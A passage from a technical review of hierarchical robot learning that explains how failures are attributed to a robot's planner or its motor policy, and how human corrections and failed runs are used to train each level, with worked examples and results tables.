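Teleoperated corrections require suitable controls, a working robot and a person to supervise it. The operator also needs enough skill to succeed where the robot is failing. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), an operator using the default controls completed a precise insertion in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle only about 40 per cent of the time. Researchers can discard failed attempts when they record ordinary demonstrations, but a correction has to work the first time because they can't reliably recreate the exact situation in which the robot failed.

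The study made the task easier by changing how far the gripper moved for a given movement of the operator's hand. When the gripper moved twice as far as the hand, the operator reached the target quickly but overshot it. When it moved half as far, corrections succeeded more often and took fewer attempts.

Another way to reduce the pressure is to correct the robot after it has finished its attempt. *PACER* (2026) does this for taking computers apart. The robot first trained on 710 demonstrations and then made 350 attempts by itself. After each eligible failure or near miss, an operator immediately demonstrated a correction from the position where the robot had stopped. The operator doesn't have to seize control of a moving arm, but the method can't prevent the original mistake.

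Typing is much simpler and, for RT-H, requires only a keyboard. But it can be slower than teleoperation if the model doesn't respond well. Belkhale and colleagues describe an operator who types "move arm left" to position the gripper over a bowl, but the arm goes too far. This rarely happened on familiar tasks but was more likely on unfamiliar ones.

*Hi-WM*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues, moves some of the correction into a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. A person corrects the robot inside this simulation and can return to an earlier moment to try several corrections. This avoids resetting real objects, but errors in the simulated contact could make the corrections misleading.

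*HIER*, a 2026 method, combines simulated practice with human corrections on a real arm. It trains an exploration copy of the policy on imagined runs, then has the copy perform the task with occasional human help. It selects the better corrected runs and trains the original policy on them. The abstract reports success rates of nearly 100 per cent across several tasks, and improvements of more than 50 per cent over training on demonstrations alone. Further tests indicated that both the imagined runs and the human corrections contributed.

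A correction by hand can also become a command. The "talk-and-tweak" method in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts human corrections into language commands and uses them as a new dataset for training the policy, according to the project page, *hil daft*.

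## Finding which level caused a failure

A person correcting a robot can choose another skill, reword a command or take over the controls. These fix different errors, so the person needs some idea of which level failed. The final state of the room often doesn't show this. If a spill is still on the table, the planner may never have issued a command to fetch the sponge, or the gripper may have dropped the sponge on the way.

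Ahn and colleagues separated these possibilities by scoring SayCan's runs for both plan success and execution success. For plan success, raters judged whether the chosen skills would accomplish the instruction, regardless of what the arm then did. For execution success, raters watched the video and judged whether the robot had accomplished the instruction.

### Dividing up SayCan's failures

Ahn and colleagues tested the same 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen.

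| | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Plan success | 84% | 81% |
| Execution success | 74% | 60% |
| Lost to an invalid plan | 16 points | 19 points |
| Lost after a valid plan | 10 points | 21 points |
| Execution success when the plan was valid | 88% | 74% |

The last three rows are simple arithmetic, and the last two assume that every successful run had a valid plan. This is plausible, but readers can't check it because the published results give rates for families of instructions, not for single runs. If so, planning accounts for 16 of the 26 percentage points of failure in the mock kitchen and 19 of the 40 in the real one. The real kitchen's totals are slightly uncertain. The rates for its seven families imply about 80 valid plans and 59 successful runs out of 101, which would make planning responsible for 21 of 42 failures, still about half.

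Moving to the real kitchen barely affected the planner, but failures after a valid plan doubled. For instructions that spelled out each step, plan success was 93 per cent in both kitchens, while execution success fell from 87 to 47 per cent. Some of that drop is probably due to chance. Execution success fell only from 93 to 73 per cent for a matching family of instructions, which asked for similar jobs in ordinary words, such as "throw away the apple". Both families required much the same work from the arm, and with 15 instructions in each, the gap between 47 and 73 per cent is four runs.

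Ahn and colleagues also replaced PaLM with FLAN, a weaker language model, and kept the skills the same. Plan success fell to 70 per cent and execution success to 61 per cent, so the robot successfully carried out 87 per cent of valid plans, almost exactly the same share as with PaLM. The weaker planner didn't seem to make the arm's work harder or easier, which supports treating the two levels separately, at least in this kitchen.

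The drawer tasks are the extreme case, with 100 per cent plan success and 33 per cent execution success. The robot usually failed because it didn't open the drawer far enough or close it fully. It hid a can in the drawer 83 per cent of the time but never put away two drinks, which required a longer chain of skills.

Such totals help engineers decide what to work on, but they are less useful for explaining why a particular run failed.

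### Assigning blame in a single run

One way to locate a failure is to follow the information through the robot's software and assign the failure to the first stage whose output the next stage can't reliably use. Fu, Nan and colleagues (2026) did this in *NovaPlan*. In their system, a vision-language model proposes the next step, and a video model generates clips of a human hand performing it. The software then picks a clip, estimates depth, tracks the object or the hand, and turns the movement into a path for the gripper. If the depth estimate is distorted and the tracker then produces a useless path, Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to depth estimation.

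They applied this rule to three tasks, with ten trials each:

| Stage | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tracking the object in three dimensions | 20.0% |
| Estimating depth | 12.9% |
| Calibrating the imagined hand | 6.7% |
| Choosing and carrying out the grasp | 5.9% |
| Selecting a video | 1.2% |
| Checking the result | 1.2% |
| Generating video, outlining objects, planning a recovery | 0% |

These are failure rates for each stage, so they don't add up to 100 per cent. The task sometimes succeeded even when a stage failed. The robot completed 23 of the 30 trials, partly because it could follow the imagined hand when it lost track of the object.

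The rule works well when bad output is easy to recognise, as with a distorted depth map. It works less well for a planner that sends commands, because a wrong command can still be usable. If the planner sends "pick up the glass" when it should deal with the puddle, every stage receives usable input, but the table stays wet. Whether an output is usable also depends on what comes next. In one task, the robot sorted blocks into containers. A small depth error that would be harmless above an open dish could jam the block that had to fit tightly into a cup.

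Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, looked for the original error in a run and ignored its consequences. They studied a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen. Its planner, the language model Kimi K3, sends short instructions to a VLA that both drives the base and moves the arm. The robot succeeded in 19 of 100 runs. For each of the 81 failures, the reviewers:

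1. Marked every candidate error, such as a missed grasp, a skipped step or a bad place to stand.
2. Checked the next three replanning attempts, each consisting of a new decision, an action and a new observation. If the robot completed the affected step in that time, they dropped the error.
3. Looked through the rest of the run and dropped any error that the robot corrected later.
4. Blamed the earliest remaining error that prevented the task from being completed.

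If the robot never picks up the sponge, a later attempt to put it in the sink will also fail, but the error still counts as a grasping failure. It counts as a placement failure if the robot retries the grasp successfully and then drops the sponge beside the sink. By this method, 17 failures came from planning, 21 from travelling or standing in the wrong place, and 43 from manipulation.

The VLA succeeded at single skills 80 per cent of the time, so some of these failures were bound to happen in long tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated that if every step independently succeeded at that rate, the robot would succeed 41 per cent of the time on average across their tasks, which had between two and 15 steps. It actually succeeded 19 per cent of the time, even though it could retry. Much of the difficulty therefore came from combining skills.

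### How far reviewers agree

Rules like these still leave room for judgement, so Wang and colleagues had three reviewers independently label 30 of the failed runs. All three chose the same level in 26. The resulting Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86. It comes from the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All three reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30 runs. If they split two to one on the other four, one of the three pairs of reviewers agreed on each of those runs, and the observed pairwise agreement is (26 + 4/3) / 30, or about 0.91. Reviewers who assigned the three labels at random in the same proportions would have a pairwise agreement of about 0.38. Correcting for chance gives (0.91 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or roughly 0.86.

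In a second sample of 30 runs, the reviewers chose from 11 narrower causes without knowing which version of the robot they were watching. They all agreed on 24 of the runs, and kappa for the sample was 0.79. Most disagreements were between similar execution errors, such as a bad placement and a poor grasp.

This is high agreement, but the reviewers had the planner's full history and the simulator's record of where every object was, which a person in a kitchen would not have. Agreement also shows only that people can apply the rule consistently. Three reviewers who always blame the earliest error will agree even when a different later choice could have saved the run.

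Giving each failed run a single label also hides any later failure that the first one prevented. Wang and colleagues left the VLA unchanged and added four aids: guides made from demonstration videos, a searchable memory of past images, corrections to where the robot stands, and small adjustments to the gripper's position. Success rose from 19 to 47 per cent. Six of the 17 runs that had failed in planning now failed in manipulation, as did six of the 21 that had failed in travel or positioning. Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, although the aids rescued nine of the original 43. Someone comparing only these totals might think that the arm had got worse.

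Adding the aids also tests the labels. If a run really failed because the robot stood in the wrong place, correcting its position should help. Wang and colleagues added the aids one after another and counted 40 cases in which a new aid rescued a failed run. In 29 of these, the reviewers had blamed the level that the aid was meant to help. The positioning aid, for example, rescued 11 runs labelled as positioning failures and four labelled as manipulation failures. Some rescues were probably luck, because in 12 cases a run that had succeeded failed after an aid was added. Still, the labels predicted fairly well which kind of help would work.

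### Blame as a probability

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution*, don't insist on one culprit. Their robot chooses a grasp and keeps it while a separate policy completes the task, such as stacking a cube or pouring from a cup. A trained model estimates the probability of three causes:

- The robot gripped a part of the object that doesn't suit the task.
- The grip was unstable, so the object slipped or fell.
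- The policy that moved the object after the grasp wasn't good enough.

Both halves of Xu and colleagues' system belong to the motor level, in this report's terms. They call the movement after the grasp "planning", but it involves no language planner. Their method is still useful for finding which level caused a failure, because it gets its training labels by repeating a run instead of asking people which part was at fault.

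The software holds the grasp fixed and runs the rest of the task several times with small random changes. If the robot clearly gripped the wrong part, the software labels the failure as a wrong grip. Otherwise, if the task succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, the grasp must be workable, so the software attributes the occasional failure to the later movement. If the task succeeds at most 20 per cent of the time and the object keeps slipping, the software attributes the failure to the grip. Between those limits, it discards the case or gives it a soft label that divides the failure between the grip and the later movement.

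Suppose a robot tries to pour from a cup ten times with each of three grasps. With the first grasp it succeeds nine times, so the software attributes the one failure to the pouring movement. With the second it drops the cup nine times, so the software attributes those failures to the grasp. With the third it succeeds five times, and the software can't determine whether the grasp or the pouring movement caused the failures.

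The trained model then estimates the probability of each possible cause of a new failure. Its inputs are the task, the images, the grasp and a summary of what happened, including drops and collisions. When its estimate for an unfamiliar grasp is uncertain, it gives more weight to the labels of similar grasps. If it assigns 0.1 to a wrong grip, 0.3 to an unstable grip and 0.6 to poor later movement, the grasp gets 40 per cent of the responsibility and the later movement 60 per cent.

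Leaving doubtful failures unlabelled worked better than guessing. With limits of 20 and 80 per cent, the complete system, which trained on these diagnoses, reached a final success rate of 80.7 per cent in one test setting. When Xu and colleagues set both limits at 45 per cent, so that almost every case got a firm label, it reached only 59.3 per cent.

Their model reproduced the labels almost perfectly with several reasonable choices of limits, but those labels came from the same rule it was trained to imitate, so the test doesn't show that it found the true cause. Xu and colleagues say they don't intend the labels as causal ground truth. The rule also depends on the quality of the policy at the time. A jerky policy might shake a cup loose from a reasonable grip in nearly every attempt, and the software would record an unstable grasp.

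The same approach could be tried one level up. An engineer could repeat the planner's command from the same starting position and count the successes. If "pick up the sponge" works nine times in ten, a single failure is an ordinary miss. If it never works, the motor policy may lack a skill it should have, or the planner may have asked for something that no policy could do from that position.

### Replacing a level to see what changes

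Oracle substitution tests a level directly. Researchers replace that level with a person or a perfect component, leave everything else unchanged, and see how many failures disappear.

SayCan's figures show what to expect from such a test. In the real kitchen, 81 per cent of plans were valid, and the robot completed 74 per cent of the tasks that had a valid plan. With a perfect planner and the same arm, success would rise from 60 to about 74 per cent. With a perfect arm and the same planner, it would rise to 81. The first change recovers 14 points and the second 21, which leaves five of the 40 lost points that only both changes together would recover. (This assumes that the arm would do as well on the newly valid plans as on the old ones. It might do worse, since instructions that are hard to plan often have more steps.)

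Planning accounts for 19 points in the table of SayCan's failures, but a perfect planner would recover only 14 of them, because the arm would have failed anyway in the other five. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when their planning failures turned into manipulation failures.

YAY Robot and RT-H are the best-known tests in which a person takes the place of the upper level, and their results seem to conflict. YAY Robot still failed to pack the full bag at least half the time when people corrected its commands as it worked, which suggests that the motor policy caused those failures. RT-H succeeded nearly every time once people corrected its language motions, so its failures seem to have come from choosing the wrong language motions.

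Both can be true because the two systems put the boundary between levels in different places. YAY Robot's motor policy generates about four seconds of movement from each command, whereas RT-H produces a language motion before every action. A person who replaces RT-H's language motions therefore makes many small decisions that YAY Robot leaves to the motor policy, and the lower level has less to get wrong. The tasks also differed. Fitting a tape holder into a small bag requires more precision than turning a bowl upright, and commands like "left" and "forward" don't specify a distance in millimetres.

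An oracle result therefore applies only to the boundary, motor policy and tasks tested. If the person acting as the oracle chooses poor commands, as the expert in the π0.5 tests may have done, the test overstates how many failures the motor level caused.

Fu and colleagues used the method to make a fairer comparison, giving three rival systems correct lists of steps to test their movement alone. Of these, π0.5 could stack only two layers of a four-block tower, while NovaFlow placed the third block in 70 per cent of trials and the fourth in 30 per cent. These failures can't come from choosing the wrong block, but they could come partly from wording, because a policy may follow some phrasings of a correct step better than others.

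Researchers can also replace a component with a worse one to measure how much the system depends on it. NovaPlan selected a bad video only 1.2 per cent of the time. But when Fu and colleagues removed the picture of how the object moves during each clip, it chose a physically possible video only 42.4 per cent of the time, down from 98.8. The picture matters because a clip can end with the block in the right place even though the block got there in an impossible way. A system can depend heavily on a component that rarely fails, so an engineer who removed the component because it caused few failures would make the system worse.

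### Detecting failures automatically

People can't review recordings fast enough for a robot to recover during a run. *REFLECT* (2023), by Liu, Bahety and Song, was an early attempt to automate this work. It summarises a robot's experiences to explain and correct its failures. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, to examine each failed run three times and suggest where it went wrong. People then checked the suggestions against the recordings and made the final decision. Codex also worked after the run had ended, and it had simulator records that the robot never received.

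NovaPlan detects failures during the run. A vision-language model can catch a bad step before the robot moves by checking each imagined video for the right object, realistic physics, the right motion and the right result. After the robot moves, the model compares images of the scene before and after the action with the last frame of the imagined video, which shows the intended result. It correctly classified actions as successes or failures 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent without the imagined frame.

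The difference compounds over a long task, which needs many such judgements. If errors are independent, a detector that is right 98.8 per cent of the time will get ten judgements in a row right in about 89 per cent of runs, compared with 48 per cent for one that is right 92.9 per cent of the time. These accuracy figures also combine missed failures with false alarms. If nine steps in ten succeed, a detector that always reports success is right 90 per cent of the time but misses every failure.

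A reliable record of every step would narrow down which level caused a failure, though finding a failed step isn't enough to identify the level. If a step's result doesn't match its command, the motor policy is probably at fault. If every step matched its command and the person's request is still unmet, the plan must be wrong. For example, if the person asked the robot to put the glass away and wipe the table, the robot might put the glass away correctly but never receive a command to wipe the table. Distinguishing these cases requires a detector that compares each step's result with its command and a second check that compares the final scene with the original request, because the final scene alone doesn't show which level failed.

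Signals from the robot's software are a poor substitute for checking the scene. Wang and colleagues tell their planner not to treat a finished VLA call as proof that the step is complete, or a closed gripper as proof that it is holding anything.

### Failures with more than one cause

Many of the failures in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* occurred between the levels. The robot got to the right counter but stopped where its arm couldn't comfortably reach the object. The VLA had driven it there, which suggests a motor failure, but the planner had then treated the journey as finished and issued a grasp command. Wang and colleagues put these cases in their own category and added a check before the arm moves. The robot goes ahead if the target is within 75 centimetres, can shift its base slightly if it is up to a metre away, and looks for a new place to stand if it is farther. Removing this check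 from the finished system cut its success rate from 47 to 36 per cent. The check measures only distance, so a position can pass even if the arm would hit a cupboard door from there.

Commands can leave out something that matters later. Suppose a planner sends "pick up the cup", and the motor policy grips it firmly by the rim. Both the command and the grasp are reasonable until the robot has to pour from the cup. One of Xu and colleagues' test instructions avoids this problem by telling the robot to pick up the cup by its red handle. A planner could have included that detail, or a motor policy given the final goal could have chosen the handle itself. If a person corrects only the failed pouring, neither the planner nor the motor policy gets the information it needed.

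SayCan's drawer skills raise a similar difficulty. Ahn and colleagues had no trained affordance score for them, so they counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. The planner therefore treated skills that often failed as if they would work. Raters called the plans valid, and by that standard the failures were entirely in execution. A more accurate score would not have produced a better plan, since the robot had no other way to put a can in the drawer, but it might have given the robot a reason to ask for help.

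The cause of a failure is harder to identify when the robot has another way to do the task. Suppose it can wipe up a spill with a sponge, which works 30 per cent of the time, or with a cloth, which works 90 per cent. The planner selects the sponge, and the gripper misses it until time runs out. Raters would probably accept the plan, so SayCan's scoring would count this as an execution failure. The rules in *NovaPlan* and *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* would also attribute the failure to the arm, the first because the command was usable and the second because the missed grasp is the earliest obvious error. Repeating the command would give a success rate between 20 and 80 per cent, so a method like that of Xu and colleagues might discard the case.

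Yet a planner that chose the cloth would have raised the chance of success by 60 points. Training the arm to use the sponge as well as it uses the cloth would have done the same, and making both changes would add nothing more. In the SayCan example, some failures needed both levels to improve, so the separate gains added up to less than the gain from improving both. Here either improvement is enough, so the separate gains add up to twice the gain from improving both. An engineer who ran only one of the two substitution tests would conclude that the level they had replaced was the cause.

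## Deciding which level should learn from a correction

When a change to either level would prevent a failure, as with the sponge and the cloth, engineers can train the planner to work around the weak skill or train the arm until the workaround is unnecessary. The better option depends on how much the person values each result and how far the skill can improve.

### A good plan with a weak skill

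Suppose a robot can deal with a spill by wiping it up, which the person wants, or by pushing it aside, which they will accept. A failed attempt is worth nothing to them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Plan | Worth if it succeeds | Success rate | Average worth per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the spill aside | 0.6 | 80% | 0.48 |
| Wipe it up, with the present arm | 1.0 | 40% | 0.40 |
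| Wipe it up, after more training | 1.0 | 70% | 0.70 |

A planner that learns only from outcomes will learn to push spills aside rather than wipe them up. That is the right choice while wiping succeeds 40 per cent of the time, as it does now, but the wrong one once wiping succeeds more than 48 per cent of the time. The robot may never reach that rate, because once the planner stops choosing to wipe, the motor policy gets no more wiping attempts to learn from.

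Recording only success or failure makes this worse, because it leaves out how much the person prefers a wiped counter. Pushing then scores 80 per cent against 40 for wiping, and it still scores higher, 80 to 70, after the arm has improved.

Feedback on plans alone has the opposite fault. A person comparing the two plans would choose wiping every time, even if the arm succeeded only once in 20 attempts. The planner learns to wipe, the counter stays wet six times out of ten, and nothing in the feedback shows that the arm needs training. Until someone notices, the person gets 0.40 per spill instead of the 0.48 they could have had.

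If the arm needs 20 practice attempts and stays at 40 per cent success throughout, the robot loses 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 during training compared with pushing. It gains 0.70 − 0.48 = 0.22 on each later spill, so it makes up the loss after eight spills. In a home with one spill a year, the workaround is probably good enough.

This assumes that practice helps. *EXIMO* (2026) describes a way to improve a VLA's skill without retraining the large model. A small second policy takes the VLA's proposed action as input and adds an adjustment, so the robot carries out a = a_VLA + Δa. Reinforcement learning trains the small policy to raise the success rate. This is extremely hard when the VLA almost never succeeds, and easier when it already succeeds reasonably often. A wiping skill that works 40 per cent of the time is therefore a much better candidate for this training than one that never works.

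Some systems avoid choosing between the levels and train both on the same outcome. *ZeroVLN* (2026) does this for navigation, where a vision-language model requests movements and a separate action policy carries them out. The agent attempts each task G times. Attempt i has a total reward R_i, and both levels learn from its advantage over the other attempts:

A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other G − 1 attempts)

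The paper's reason is that success depends on decisions and movements over many rounds, so each round's contribution is hard to estimate. Suppose four attempts at the spill score 1.0 for a successful wipe, 0.6 for each of two pushes, and 0 for a failed wipe. The failed wipe has an advantage of 0 − 0.73 = −0.73, so training discourages both the decision to wipe and the movements that followed, although only the movements were bad. The successful wipe has an advantage of 0.6, so training encourages both. Over many attempts, the planner would increasingly choose to push while the arm was still learning to wipe, and the result would probably depend on which level learned faster.

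### Checking the plan before labelling the movement

An expert who reviews the plan first can avoid blaming a good decision for a bad movement. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this idea hierarchical guidance. They tested it in a maze and a video game, but its two levels correspond closely to a planner and its motor skills. In the version that uses DAgger at both levels:

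1. The learner attempts the whole task. If it succeeds, the expert provides no labels.
2. If it fails, the expert gives the right skill for each point where the planner made a choice. These labels train the planner.
3. The expert goes through the attempt in order and checks whether each skill did its job, stopping if the planner chose the wrong one.
4. If the planner chose correctly but the skill failed, the expert labels the right action at every step of that skill. These labels train the skill.

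If the planner sends "pick up the glass" when it should send "pick up the sponge", and the gripper then knocks the glass over, the expert corrects the command and ignores the grasp, because a good planner would not have had the arm reach for the glass. If the planner correctly chooses to wipe but the arm fails, the expert labels the wiping movements, which gives the arm training it would not have received from outcome feedback.

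Hierarchical guidance relies on the expert's plan also being right for the learner. An expert who can wipe will always label wiping as correct, even if the robot arm will never learn to do it, so the method doesn't teach the robot to work around skills it can't learn.

Its main advantage is the amount of labelling it saves. Le and colleagues suppose that checking a result costs one unit of effort, and that labelling costs one unit for each choice or action. If a task has m skills of n actions each, labelling a whole failed attempt costs mn. Hierarchical guidance costs at most m for the skill labels, m for the checks and n for the actions of one failed skill, which gives a ratio of

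(2m + n) / mn

With ten skills of 50 actions each, the ratio is 70 / 500, or 14 per cent. This excludes checking whether each complete attempt succeeded, which both methods also require.

To turn this into a limit on the expert's total effort, Le and colleagues also have to limit the number of mistakes. They assume a learner that starts with a finite list of possible policies, one of which always agrees with the expert. The learner acts by majority vote and, after each mistake, deletes every policy that voted for it. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so a learner with 1,024 candidates can make at most ten. Neural networks don't learn this way, and the proof compares worst cases, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the likely saving in effort.

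The maze experiment supports the argument. Each maze had 16 rooms with lava to avoid, and the planner chose which neighbouring room to enter. The hierarchical learner's success rate approached 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 episodes, and it needed a fraction of the action labels that ordinary DAgger did. It used most of those labels early on, then mainly needed labels for its choice of room. But the expert was a program that calculated the best route. The experiment counted labels but didn't measure how long a person would take to provide them, or how often the person would make mistakes.

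Le and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which the expert labels only the planner's choices and the skills learn by reinforcement. If the planner makes a bad choice, the software stops saving experience from that episode, so the skills don't train on situations they shouldn't be in. In the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, 81 of 100 runs learned the first three of four skills, though almost half failed to learn the last and longest one. When both levels learned by reinforcement, no run mastered even the second skill, fetching a key, because the planner's bad choices had filled the skills' training data with useless experience.

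The hybrid would suit a person who can't teleoperate a robot but knows what it should do next. Le and colleagues point out that their human expert didn't need to be able to play the game. The expert did have to provide a way to detect when each skill had succeeded, which is easier when the skill is getting a key in a video game than when it is cleaning a counter.

They also gave each skill its own network, because training a shared network on a new skill made it worse at earlier ones. A VLA stores all its skills in one network, so correcting how it wipes could make it worse at grasping.

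### Sending a spoken correction to the right level

In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a language model decides which level each spoken correction concerns. The system, DROC, uses GPT-4 to divide a request into skills and write a short program for each, and these programs control a one-armed robot at a table.

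Suppose a person asks the robot to put some scissors in a closed drawer, and it reaches for the scissors first. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a plan-level correction and replans accordingly. When the gripper then misses the handle, the person says, "Move a little bit to the right." GPT-4 classifies this as a skill-level correction and writes new code for the movement.

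Some remarks make sense only in context. "A bit more", for example, refers to the robot's previous movement, so GPT-4 first determines whether a remark depends on the latest exchange, the initial one or neither. It also determines what the person's directions are relative to. If the robot is opening a drawer, "move forward a bit" probably means towards the drawer.

DROC then saves a lesson for the level that needed correcting. Lessons about plans include the user's preferences and facts about the robot, such as that it can hold only one thing at a time. Lessons about skills include the gripper's position and how far to pull a drawer. For a new task, GPT-4 picks out similar past tasks, and the software compares images of the objects. This prevents the robot from using a grasp it learned on a round knob to open a drawer with a horizontal handle. GPT-4 receives the saved lessons in its prompt,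 and its weights do not change.

Zha and colleagues tested plan-level lessons on seven pairs of tasks, with three trials for each. The robot received corrections on one task and then attempted a related one. They compared DROC with a version that saved whole plans without extracting lessons from them.

| What the lesson was about | Corrections on the new task, DROC | Corrections on the new task, saved plans |
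|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot can do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| The scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In separate tests on five manipulation tasks, DROC needed about half as many corrections in the first round as a system that treated every correction as a new instruction. By the third attempt, DROC needed few or none. Three of the paper's authors gave these corrections, and they presumably knew what kind of correction the system could handle.

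The robot needed less help, but the results don't show how often GPT-4 chose the right level. Zha and colleagues tested plan-level and skill-level corrections on different tasks, and they counted corrections without counting how many were misdirected. Their skills were also programs with adjustable numbers, so a remark such as "pull it further" could change a distance. A VLA has no such number to edit, so the remark would have to become a new command or a training example.

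DROC chooses a level based on what the remark is about, but that level may not be the one worth changing. If it saved "just push it aside" as a preference after three failed wipes, the robot could keep pushing spills aside even after it had learned to wipe them.

### Training the planner on failed runs

Robots and their operators produce many failed runs, which engineers usually leave out of the training data. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes VINE, a system that uses these runs to train only its planner. The planner learns from both successes and failures which plans are likely to work, while the motor policy learns only from successes.

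Before the robot moves, the planner builds a tree of possible plans. It proposes several next steps, predicts how each would change the scene, and proposes further steps from there. A value function V scores each predicted scene, and the robot follows the plan with the best score. For each scene in the recordings, the training target for V is:

- 1 if the task has succeeded
- 0 if it has failed beyond recovery
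- γV(next scene) otherwise, with γ again slightly below 1

If the robot has to put an object in a drawer that already contains a box, the planner can compare pushing the box aside, taking it out and leaving it where it is. Park and colleagues recorded 240 attempts at this task by teleoperation, using all three strategies. They also recorded 450 attempts at inserting plugs into a power strip, and 218 of them failed.

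| System | Trained on or shown failures | Plug insertion | Drawer packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, a VLA with no planner | No | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| π0, trained on labelled successes and failures | Yes | 30.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o as planner | No | 52.2% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o as planner, with failures in its prompt | Yes | 48.8% | 68.3% |
| VINE without failures | No | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| Full VINE | Yes | 61.1% | 75.2% |

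These are success rates in simulation. Adding failures to the VLA's training made it worse, whereas the planner that learned from them did best on both tasks. The difference was larger in unfamiliar settings, where full VINE inserted the plugs 42.2 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent for the version trained without failures. On a real arm, VINE succeeded more often than π0 at packing both a sponge and a towel. With a towel of an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for π0.

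The comparison doesn't show that only the planner should learn from failures. RECAP, for example, has improved a motor policy using failed attempts. VINE's version without failures also lacked a trained value function and scored plans by the model's confidence instead, so some of the gain may have come from a better way to compare plans.

The scores are probably too high. Park and colleagues describe V as a probability of success, but their training formula gives a weight of 0.7 to errors where V is too low and 0.3 to errors where it is too high, which pushes V up. This contradicts their statement that the training method discourages overestimation. For a step that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the best value under this formula is about 0.61. The planner can still choose between two single steps because their ranking stays the same, but a robot that used V to decide when to ask for help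 would ask too rarely.

The failures in the main experiments also happened while a human was driving the arm. They show which strategies were difficult for a human, but different ones may be difficult for the motor policy. In another test, Park and colleagues used 600 runs by a trained policy instead, and average success rose only from 38.9 to 40.6 per cent. That test used different tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the source of the failures mattered.

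VINE finds workarounds. It counts every success as equally good, so in the spill example it would choose pushing. The failed runs also don't improve the motor policy's poor recovery from disturbances, which Park and colleagues acknowledge.

### When the arm improves and the planner's data goes stale

Records of which plans worked describe the arm as it was at the time. Suppose the planner has records of 100 attempts at wiping, 40 of them successful. Engineers then improve the arm to a 70 per cent success rate, and it makes 20 more attempts, of which 14 succeed. The combined rate is 54 out of 120, or 45 per cent. That makes wiping seem worth 0.45, still less than the 0.48 for pushing, so the planner goes on choosing the worse plan. It would need 37 new attempts at the better rate before wiping came out ahead. (These numbers are invented too.)

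Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. The arm is part of the planner's environment, so a change in the arm changes the effect of each command. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes training the parts separately as a straightforward remedy. YAY Robot does this by freezing its motor policy. But its planner may learn to send "move to the left" because the arm reaches too far right. If someone later fixes the arm, the same command will make it miss to the left.

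Freezing also limits how good the skills can become. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the HIRO method, compared a lower level that was trained first and then frozen with one that kept learning. The one that kept learning became better at reaching the planner's goals, because it could practise in new parts of the environment as the planner reached them.

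HIRO keeps old records useful by changing the command stored with them. An earlier method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), also changes the command but chooses the replacement differently. Suppose the planner told an old version of the arm to move a sponge 10 centimetres, and the arm moved it only 6. The current arm covers three quarters of any distance it is told to move, so the record no longer shows what a 10-centimetre command would do.

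| Method | Replacement command | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HAC | Move 6 cm | The sponge moved 6 cm |
| HIRO | Move 8 cm | The current arm would move 6 cm if told to move 8 |

HAC's record would be right for an ideal arm, but this arm would move only 4.5 centimetres if commanded to move 6. HIRO searches for the command that makes the recorded actions most likely under the current motor policy, so its record matches how the arm now behaves. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also criticises HAC for producing new labels that don't fit the current policy.

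Relabelling can help the motor policy as well. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) stores a run under an instruction that the robot actually fulfilled. If a robot tries to wipe a spill and pushes it aside instead, the run becomes a successful example of pushing. This gets more training data from the same runs, but it can't supply examples of wiping if the arm never manages it.

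*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) identifies a weakness in each method. HAC considers only where the arm ended up, so it doesn't distinguish a run that moved the sponge 6 cm without trouble from one that moved it 6 cm and knocked over a glass. HIRO includes what happened on the way, but it assigns the feedback to a different command from the one the planner chose. In the sponge example, the planner chose "move 10 cm" but learns about "move 8 cm", and it gets no direct information about its own choice.

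Their method, HTB, uses the part of the record that doesn't go out of date. If the robot was in situation s, took action a and reached situation s′, that remains true however the motor policy changes. HTB therefore learns the value of individual actions while the robot follows a command l. If t steps remain before the planner chooses again, the update is

Q_t(s, l, a) = r + V_{t−1}(s′, l)

where r is the reward for that step. V is the value of Q for the action the current motor policy would take. When only one step remains, the software replaces V_{t−1} with the value of the planner's next choice. Old recordings can then be used to estimate what a chosen command is worth with the present arm, as long as they include actions similar to the ones it would take. HTB combines these updates with HIRO-style relabelling.

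In a simulated task that combined walking with moving an object, HTB succeeded 32.8 per cent of the time and HIRO 9.6 per cent, averaged over five training runs each. On a similar task, HTB succeeded 14 per cent of the time and HIRO never did, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. These planners set goals as positions in space. The same ideas could apply to spoken commands, but words are harder to adjust than distances because no command lies halfway between "wipe" and "push aside".

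### Learning from comparisons between runs

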